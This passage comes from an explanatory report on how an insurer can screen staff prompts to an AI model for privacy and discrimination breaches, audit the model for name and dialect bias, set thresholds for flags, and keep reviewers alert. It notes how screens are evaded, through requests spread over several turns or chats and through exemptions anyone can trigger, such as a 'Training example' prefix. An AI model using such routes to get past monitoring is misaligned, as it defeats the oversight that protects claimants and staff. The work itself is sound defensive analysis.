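| "Send claims from these three postcodes for a fraud check." | A possible proxy, but not who lives there or whether the fraud is real | REVIEW |
| "Does the exclusion apply to this claim?" (with the claim file) | Nothing wrong | ALLOWED |

The first prompt states the prohibited reason, but recognising graduation year as a proxy for age takes more knowledge. Someone who finished a degree at 22 in 2010 is now about 38, so the shortlist would exclude most older graduates without mentioning age. The screen can catch this because the insurer listed graduation year in its policy, but it may miss an unlisted proxy.

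Requests that single out postcodes are harder to judge. A request that names three postcodes may be reasonable if a fraud ring operates there, but it may be discriminatory if the areas have little in common except that many immigrants live there. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a person has to look at the fraud evidence and at who lives in those areas.

The handler's question about the exclusion is neutral, but the assistant might still be more likely to deny the claim if the name in the file is Mehmet Yilmaz than if it is Thomas Becker. Screening the answer wouldn't help much, because a biased denial can look exactly like a fair one. The adjuster sees only one version of the file and may also adopt the model's bias.

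### Paired tests

To find this kind of bias, the insurer can run a paired test. For each of a set of old claim files, the insurer makes two copies that differ only in the claimant's name and asks the assistant the same question about both. Because everything else is identical, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name.

Suppose the insurer tests 400 pairs, and the assistant gives both copies the same recommendation in 370 of them. In the other 30, it denies Yilmaz but not Becker in 20 and Becker but not Yilmaz in 10. Yilmaz's denial rate is 2.5 percentage points higher, but this could be due to chance. If the name made no difference, each of these 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time. With 1,600 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 40, and one at least that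 uneven would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that precise comparisons of decision rates require many queries per group.

The choice of files also affects the result. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, swapped the phrase that identified a person in otherwise identical case files. Its content moderation task used a case deliberately close to the line between keeping a post and sending it for review. Borderline files reveal bias well because an obviously valid claim will probably be paid whatever the claimant's name. But they exaggerate how often bias changes a result in ordinary work. To estimate that, the insurer needs a sample that resembles its real claims.

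Testing for discrimination should also compare the full responses, not just the final recommendations. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi and Gholami Davodi (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice while changing the user's age, gender or nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more when it addressed younger men. At the insurer, the assistant might recommend payment for both claimants but ask one of them for more documents.

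Changing the name may not be enough either. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text stated their race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. The insurer could therefore run another set of pairs in which the claimant's letter is written differently but the facts stay the same.

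### Groups that screens flag too often

The screen can also be biased. If it wrongly holds letters from some groups of claimants more often than others, those groups wait longer for their money, even if the assistant treats every claim fairly.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence, which came mainly from social media. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the cause was that the people who labelled the training data had rated the dialect as more offensive. They did so less often when told which dialect the writer was probably using. Davidson and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Earlier work had shown that a classifier can wrongly treat a word for an identity as a sign of abuse if the word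 appears mostly in abusive training examples.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five English dialects. Another model translated the results back to check that the meaning had survived. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Random typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount didn't have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unusual spelling.

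By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service was too lenient with dialect. It detected 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, but 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English and 4.6 fewer in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness with Bavarian compared to standard German, and with Egyptian Arabic compared to standard Arabic. These rates come from image prompts and shouldn't be applied directly to insurance claims, but they show that a screen can be too strict or too lenient with the same dialect, depending on the product.

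In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences from the web that contained identity terms. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 30.1% and 19.4%. All these sentences had already triggered at least one older filter, so the rates for ordinary text are probably lower. The sentences were also not matched pairs. Of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but 99.3% contained a word from a list of sexual terms, so their content may explain much of the result.

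Chance and Chang found that WildGuard, a guard model designed for conversations with AI, flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs they studied in their 300 social media posts. Claims staff will rarely see reclaimed slurs, but an assault claim or a complaint may quote a slur word for word, and a screen that reacts to the word alone would hold the file.

Kim and colleagues removed the dialect gap in NSFW-T by retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect. An insurer that buys a guard model with fixed categories may have to ask the supplier to retrain it this way. If the model instead reads a screening policy, the insurer can add dialect examples and exceptions to that policy, though the uneven results for reclaimed slurs suggest that this won't always work. With either kind of model, the insurer can run paired prompts through the screen and compare the false positive rates for each group.

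### Breaches spread over a conversation

A screen that checks each prompt separately can miss a breach that develops over several messages. For example, a handler might ask the assistant to list all open claims with each claimant's year of birth, then to sort the list with the oldest people first, and finally to ask the first 40 for a second medical certificate. The last message doesn't mention age, and sorting a list is harmless. Together, however, the three requests impose an extra requirement on older claimants, which the insurer's policy prohibits.

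One conversation that Zhang and colleagues wrote for *SafePyramid* develops similarly. Over ten exchanges, a start-up owner asks how to store voice recordings from people's homes without requesting consent each time. One message asks only for sample code to store the recordings, so a guard model would need the earlier messages to detect that the owner was trying to avoid asking for consent.

The insurer can send the guard model the whole conversation instead of just the latest prompt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says OpenAI's model can classify entire chats as well as single messages. But if the guard model rereads the conversation whenever the user writes, the amount of text it processes grows quickly. For ten messages of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 messages, instead of ten. Checking the conversation once at the end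 would require less computation, but by then the assistant may have asked 40 people for certificates.

People may also word requests to avoid detection, so a guard model will probably catch fewer of those requests than its results on ordinary prompts suggest.

Even a screen that reads whole conversations won't connect requests made in separate chats or by different employees. If one handler makes the list on Monday and a colleague sends the letters on Tuesday, neither chat shows the whole breach. The insurer could still find it in its claims records by counting how often it asks people in each age group for a second certificate.

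## Setting the flagging threshold and handling flagged prompts

When a guard model scores each prompt, the insurer has to choose the threshold above which the screen flags a prompt. A lower threshold catches more breaches but also flags more acceptable prompts. How low the insurer can reasonably set the threshold depends mostly on how rare breaches are and on what it does with each flag.

### Precision and workload

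The formula for precision follows from counting a day's flags. Of *N* prompts, *bN* are breaches and (1 − *b*)*N* are acceptable, where *b* is the base rate. A screen with a detection rate of *s* (*d* in the earlier formula) and a false positive rate of *f* correctly flags *bsN* prompts and wrongly flags (1 − *b*)*fN*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels out *N*:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

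Suppose a large insurer's staff send 100,000 prompts a day, the screen has the rates that Park and colleagues measured for PolicyGuard (*s* = 96.5% and *f* = 3.0%), and a reviewer needs two minutes for each flagged prompt.

| | 1% of prompts are breaches | 0.1% of prompts are breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches flagged | 965 | 97 |
| Acceptable prompts flagged | 2,970 | 2,997 |
| All flags | 3,935 | 3,094 |
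| Precision | 24.5% | 3.1% |
| Review time per day | 131 hours | 103 hours |
| Review time per breach found | 8 minutes | 64 minutes |

Reviewing flagged prompts for 131 hours a day would take about 22 people at six hours each. If staff became ten times more careful, the insurer would still need 17 reviewers, because almost all the work comes from acceptable prompts.

At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every breach would raise precision only from 3.1% to 3.2%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.3% would raise it to 24%. For half the flagged prompts to be real breaches, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same argument about software that looks for attacks on computer networks. An earlier version (Axelsson, 1999) estimated that such software might need a false alarm rate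 of around one in 100,000.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but the screen misses more breaches. Changing the guard model can have a similar effect. In the PolicyGuard test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a detection rate of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. At a base rate of 1%, it would produce 2,646 flags a day instead of 3,935 and save 43 hours of review, but it would also miss 136 breaches a day instead of 35. The insurer would save about 25 minutes of review for each extra breach missed, which is not worthwhile if the breach is a leaked medical history.

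This comparison suggests a rule for choosing the threshold. If a review costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L* when the prompt is a breach, it is worth doing when the chance of a breach is above *c*/*L*. With a review at €1 and a loss of €200, the cut-off is 0.5%, so even a queue with a precision of 3.1% is worth reading. The rule leaves out the time staff lose waiting for an answer, and it assumes that reviewers stay alert when almost every flag is a false alarm. It also requires the actual probability of a breach. A guard model's score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such prompts are breaches, so the insurer has to review a sample from each range of scores to find out how many are.

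### Adding a stricter second screen

A second screen can check flagged prompts before a person reviews them. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real breaches that reach it and 10% of the false flags.

| | One screen, 1% breaches | Two screens, 1% breaches | One screen, 0.1% breaches | Two screens, 0.1% breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for review | 3,935 | 1,166 | 3,094 | 387 |
| Precision | 24.5% | 74.5% | 3.1% | 22.5% |
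| Review time per day | 131 hours | 39 hours | 103 hours | 13 hours |
| Breaches missed | 35 | 132 | 4 | 13 |

The two screens together miss almost four times as many breaches as one screen, but they may let the insurer stop more. Suppose the base rate is 1% and ten reviewers can read 1,800 flags a day between them. With one screen, they never open 54% of the flags. A survey of research on security alerts, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), calls this share the uninvestigated rate. If the reviewers pick flags at random, they reach about 441 of the 965 flagged breaches. With two screens, they can read the whole queue, which contains 868 breaches.

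The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and an insurer would have to measure how its own second screen performs on prompts that the first one flagged. Those prompts are harder to classify than ordinary ones, because the first screen has already wrongly flagged every acceptable prompt among them. A second copy of the same guard model with the same policy would probably repeat most of those mistakes.

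The second screen may be more useful if it checks something different from the first. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that professional reviewers of security alarms attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detect something that has a legitimate explanation. The doctor's letter in the back-surgery claim was a benign trigger, since it did contain health data but the claim depended on that data. A better detector of health data would flag the letter again, whereas a program that looked up the type of claim could have released it.

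### Choosing a response

The insurer's response to a flag should depend on how much harm the prompt could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how confident the insurer is that the flag is right.

| Response | Possible harm | Can the insurer undo it? | Confidence in the flag | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Low | Usually | Low or unknown | A customer's name in a thank-you letter |
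| Warn | Moderate | Yes, if someone acts in time | Moderate, and the user may know more | A request for a second medical certificate with no reason given |
| Redact | Moderate to high | No | High, and the model doesn't need the data | A patient number |
| Block | High | No | High, and redaction would leave nothing useful | A spreadsheet of customers' bank details |
| Send to a person | High | No, or only at great cost | Too low for an automatic block | A full medical history that the claim may require |

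Privacy breaches and discriminatory requests cause harm at different times. Once a medical history has reached an outside company's model, the insurer can't take it back, so the screen has to act before the prompt is sent. A request to shortlist younger applicants causes harm when somebody rejects the older ones. The insurer could let the model answer that request and still prevent the harm if a reviewer sees the flag before anyone uses the list, which gives the reviewer hours instead of seconds.

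Blocking every flagged prompt would stop 2,970 acceptable prompts a day at a base rate of 1%. If the insurer has 2,000 staff, that is about three per employee every two days. Ignoring the flags isn't a solution either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive because intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

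The insurer could choose a separate response for each rule. The screen's overall precision of 24.5% might combine a rule about access keys whose flags are correct 95% of the time with a rule about health details whose flags are correct 5% of the time. The insurer could block prompts flagged by the access-key rule and send those flagged for health details to the second screen. It can start a new rule as log-only, as in Purview's simulation mode, and choose a stronger response once it knows the rule's precision.

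A warning lets the claims handler use what she knows to fix the problem. She can remove the page if she pasted it by mistake, or explain why she needs it for the claim. This works for accidents, but it won't stop someone who intends to break the rule, because the decision is still hers.

### Flags that need a person

A person should review a flagged prompt when its sensitivity depends on context that the software lacks. Park and colleagues' policy reserves its review verdict for such prompts. The request to check claims from three postcodes fits this description, because a reviewer can ask for the missing fraud evidence.

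A person should also follow up the most serious flags, even when the screen has blocked the prompt with high confidence. If a handler asks the assistant to pick out claimants of one ethnic origin, the block prevents that one answer, but someone still has to find out whether the handler has been sorting claims that way by hand.

Appeals are another good use of a reviewer's time, because a colleague who takes the trouble to object often has information the screen lacked. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* similarly suggests that, instead of monitoring network traffic more closely, an employer could block a suspicious transfer and direct the worker to a portal where they can ask for a review. The insurer shouldn't treat a lack of appeals as proof that its blocks are right, since a busy handler may just give up.

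Repeated patterns can justify a review even when each flag is weak. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, which tested ways of ranking security alerts. Their software raised an alert's score if many alerts concerned the same user or machine within a short time, if those alerts came from different rules, or if that type of alert was rare. It also factored in the rule's severity and gave less weight to alerts that recurred at regular intervals, because those often come from automated tasks.

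AUROC is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one. Random order scores 0.5. Across eight datasets, ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and the weighted combination averaged 0.92. The scores for severity alone also varied much more between datasets.

The number of different rules a person triggers may be a more useful sign than the total number of flags. Uetz and colleagues note that a harmless misconfiguration can cause many alerts, but usually from only one or a few rules. At the insurer, a letter template with a policy number in the footer might trigger the same rule 40 times in a morning. A handler who triggers the rules on customer lists, bank details and passwords in one afternoon has fewer flags but deserves a closer look. The alerts in the study came from four test networks and one company's network with a simulated attack,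 so the ranking may not work as well for claims staff, most of whom are careless at worst.

Instead of using a fixed threshold, reviewers can also rank prompts by score and work down from the highest until their time runs out. This suits prompts that the screen has already let through. If the screen holds prompts until someone releases them, a handler whose prompt is near the bottom of the list might never get an answer.

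### Estimating missed breaches

To estimate how many breaches the screen misses, the insurer can read a sample of the prompts the screen didn't flag. In the example with a base rate of 1%, there are 96,065 such prompts a day. Suppose the insurer reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no breach.

Finding no breaches in a sample of 3,000 unflagged prompts doesn't show that the screen misses none. If a share *p* of unflagged prompts are breaches, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when *p* is 0.1%, so by the usual 95% standard the insurer can't rule out a rate of about 0.1%, or some 96 missed breaches a day. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. In this example the screen actually misses 35 breaches a day, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about a third of the time.

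A clean sample is more reassuring when the screen catches many breaches. If the screen catches 965 a day and misses at most 96, its detection rate is at least 91%. If it catches only 97 and misses up to 96, the rate could be as low as 50%. To lower the upper limit to ten missed breaches a day, the insurer would have to read about 29,000 prompts, which would take more than 960 hours at two minutes each.

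The insurer can learn more from the same review effort by sampling risky prompts more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score. Pinterest then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten items. This keeps the estimate unbiased even though the sample contains a disproportionate share of risky items. In three policy areas, adding the risk score produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations.

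Every item must keep some chance of selection, or the estimate will omit breaches that the risk score misses. Weighting too heavily by the score also widens the margin of error. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the risk score made the margin of error about 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a single low-scoring violation could then change the estimate substantially.

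Errors in labelling the sample matter a great deal when breaches are rare. If *r* is the labeller's detection rate, *f* is now the labeller's false positive rate and *θ* is the true share of breaches, the measured share is *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). Take a true share of 0.1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1%. The measured share is 0.19%, almost double the truth. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model and sends a random part of them to people, who check how often the model is wrong. An insurer that knows both error rates can work backwards to the true share:

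*θ* = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

It could also have a person check every breach the model reports in the sample. That removes false reports but doesn't find any breaches the model missed.

### How rare breaches and false alarms affect reviewers

The workload figures are based on a reviewer recognising every breach in the queue. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

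In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, although they knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes among seven students did even worse. Adding reviewers to a majority vote helps only if each one is right more often than not. If each reviewer is right about a cancerous cell 48.9% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three is right only 48.4% of the time.

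Professionals seem to be affected too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 breast scans, half of which were from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had flagged 64% of the cancers. In a study that used only these scans, radiologists working without AI flagged 84%. They also wrongly flagged 33% of the healthy scans, up from about 4%, so they were readier to suspect cancer, not simply more accurate. Part of the difference may have arisen because a false alarm in a study doesn't bring a healthy woman back for more tests.

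The effect seems to be worst for the rarest targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport baggage screening and found that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared. A reviewer whose queue has a precision of 3.1% is in a similar position, which is another reason for a second screen. The second screen raises precision to 22.5%, so the reviewer has fewer prompts to read and breaches are more common among them.

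Feedback can also help. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 users of a medical labelling app sort similar images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in images with known answers and immediately told users whether they were right on those. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half the feedback images were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

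Asking for a probability instead of yes or no improved accuracy further. When 20% of feedback images were cancerous, groups of nine voting yes or no missed 28% of cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities, and software corrected these using the images with known answers, the groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones. An insurer can't afford nine reviewers for each flagged prompt, but it could mix known breaches into the queue, give immediate feedback and ask reviewers how sure they are.

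Frequent false alarms affect the people who receive warnings as well as those who review flags. Hospitals have the most experience with this because their software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. One hospital's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the software, cutting alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

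According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to dismiss the important ones too. A claims handler who has clicked through 30 pointless warnings might also dismiss one about a psychiatric diagnosis.

The evidence on cause is weaker than these figures suggest. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as proof of fatigue, because the clinician may have had a good reason. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, overriding most of them is correct. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than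 ten. But the study relied partly on self-reports and compared the nurses at a single point in time. In network security, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues that argued false positives had no significant effect on the operations it examined. The insurer should therefore ask staff why they override warnings, and check some of the overridden prompts, before concluding that staff have stopped reading the warnings.

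People who maintain a screen may also work around its false alarms by adding exceptions. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after they were added. Each exception may have been sensible at first, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it still was.

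Some exceptions are also easy to exploit. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program whose author picked the right filename. The insurer would make the same mistake if it exempted prompts that begin with "Training example", because anyone can type that. An exemption based on the claim type recorded in the claims system is harder to exploit. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date would force someone to review it.

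### The privacy of monitored staff

A prompt screen monitors the people who type the prompts. A handler might ask the assistant how to tell her manager she is pregnant, or ask for help with a message to her union. In research published with its guidance on monitoring at work, the ICO (2023) found that 70% of the public would consider monitoring by an employer intrusive.

UK law allows such monitoring but sets conditions. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* says that the employer needs a lawful basis, and that consent rarely provides one because workers may feel unable to refuse. The insurer would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. It must then show that the monitoring has a legitimate purpose and is necessary for that purpose, and that the workers' interests don't outweigh its own. If the screen is likely to capture details of employees' own health or union membership,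 the insurer must also meet one of the extra conditions for sensitive data. These principles come from the GDPR, so employers in the EU face similar requirements, and national employment law may add others.

The ICO also requires an impact assessment before an employer monitors emails and messages. It considers reading their content hard to justify if records of network traffic would serve the purpose. Traffic records can't show whether a prompt contains a medical letter, so the insurer has a good argument for letting software check the text, but a weaker one for letting people read it. A privacy officer could start with the flagged passage and read the rest of the prompt only if it isn't enough.

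The insurer should give access to flagged prompts only to trained people who need it, which would normally exclude the handler's manager. The people who write the rules don't need to read prompts either. Microsoft offers a Purview role whose holders can edit the rules for Copilot but can't read prompts or responses.

The insurer must tell staff about the monitoring before it starts, even for a trial in which the screen only logs prompts. The ICO expects employers to consult workers or their representatives early in the planning, or to record why they didn't. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, with approval from senior management and a strict time limit. A ban on personal use doesn't allow the insurer to monitor staff without limits, particularly if managers have tolerated some personal use.

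The insurer also can't freely reuse the flags for another purpose, such as rating performance. Doing so would also be unfair, because people who use the assistant more collect more false flags. At a false positive rate of 3%, a handler who sends 50 acceptable prompts a day for 220 days would collect about 330 false flags a year. A colleague who used the assistant half as much would collect half as many. If the insurer uses flags in a disciplinary case, the ICO's guidance is that the worker should be able to see the results, explain them and challenge them. Workers can generally also request copies of the personal data the monitoring has collected about them.

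UK law sets no fixed retention period, but the insurer has to justify the one it chooses and delete the data on schedule. It cannot keep prompts just in case they are useful later. This restriction seems to conflict with sampling for missed breaches, which requires the text of prompts that nobody suspected. Pinterest's sampling method offers a solution because it selects items as they arrive and keeps only a fixed number. The insurer could keep 3,000 prompts this way, remove the senders' names before anyone reads them, and delete the sample after counting the breaches.

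## How often doctors catch AI errors

An adjuster who reviews a recommended denial is supposed to notice when the assistant is wrong. Medicine has some of the most direct evidence on how well people do this, because researchers can give doctors AI advice with known errors and count how many the doctors miss. Like the adjuster, a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis has a case file, an answer from the model and the authority to reject it.

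### A trial with planted diagnostic errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

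The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to each of two groups. They offered one group ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations and the other group recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn part of the score.

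| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' scores. An adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up somewhat stronger. Suppose the doctors who got the flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice. A true loss of 14.0 points would show up as a raw gap of only 11.6.

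The adjusted figure understates the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because it averages six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on each flawed case. The average also includes doctors who ignored the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

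The training didn't fully protect the doctors from AI errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an extra safeguard on 72 doctors with AI training.

### Wrong advice from any source

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the loss resembles the effect of any wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, may also do worse.

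The trial can't separate these explanations, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. Separating them would require a third group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a human specialist. If that group's scores fell as far as the ChatGPT group's, the cause would be wrong information in general. If the ChatGPT group's fell further, the difference would measure how much extra trust doctors place in a machine. A group with no advice would show how many doctors make the same mistakes on their own.

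*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The software showed the suggestions in a random selection of consultations and only recorded them in the rest. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% of the time if not.

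Judging by the second figure, the doctors would have made most of the matching errors even without the AI. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, which probably raised both figures. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

The adjuster may have trusted the assistant because it was a machine or because it gave her the first opinion she read. The man with the bad back is affected the same way in either case, but the difference matters to the insurer because warning staff about the faults of AI addresses only the first cause.

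### Errors in drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff answer messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model drafts a reply, and a doctor edits and sends it, much as an insurance adjuster might do with a letter to a claimant.

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 drafts to review, four of which contained serious errors. One draft had the wrong name for a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

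PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* found that the 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Each of the four errors went unnoticed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Only five noticed the problem with the child's symptoms.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An insurer that treated every edited letter as properly reviewed would be making a mistake, because its adjusters can also edit a letter without catching the error.

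In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more accurate model could make its reviewers less careful. But the doctors didn't answer any messages without a draft, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the child's condition anyway.

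### Experience and medical images

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

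| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the table compares their accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with right ones, so part of the drop may be because the right suggestions helped. Comparing accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy without AI would better isolate the harm.

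A 2026 study in *Radiology* compared radiologists' performance with and without AI. It used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the radiologists' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without AI (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

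The researchers advised vendors to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, because radiologists may dismiss false alarms. A radiologist can check a false alarm by inspecting the marked spot, but she has no spot to inspect when the AI misses a cancer. An insurance adjuster has the same difficulty when a summary leaves out extra cover that the claimant bought.

Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Among scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from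 just 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't sway experts, especially as Dratsch and colleagues found that such errors do.

A doctor can also read an image correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a simulation published in October 2026, gave misleading risk estimates to doctors in training. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate. An adjuster would be doing the same if she signed the denial after noting that the doctor had only examined the claimant.

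### Overriding correct answers

A reviewer who rejected every AI answer would have a detection rate of 100%, but would also discard every correct answer. Doctors sometimes reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. In only about 8% of cases, examiners changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one after a correct suggestion.

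Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also correct, and less likely to let the AI correct their mistakes. The experience that helps radiologists resist bad advice may therefore also make doctors less willing to take good advice.

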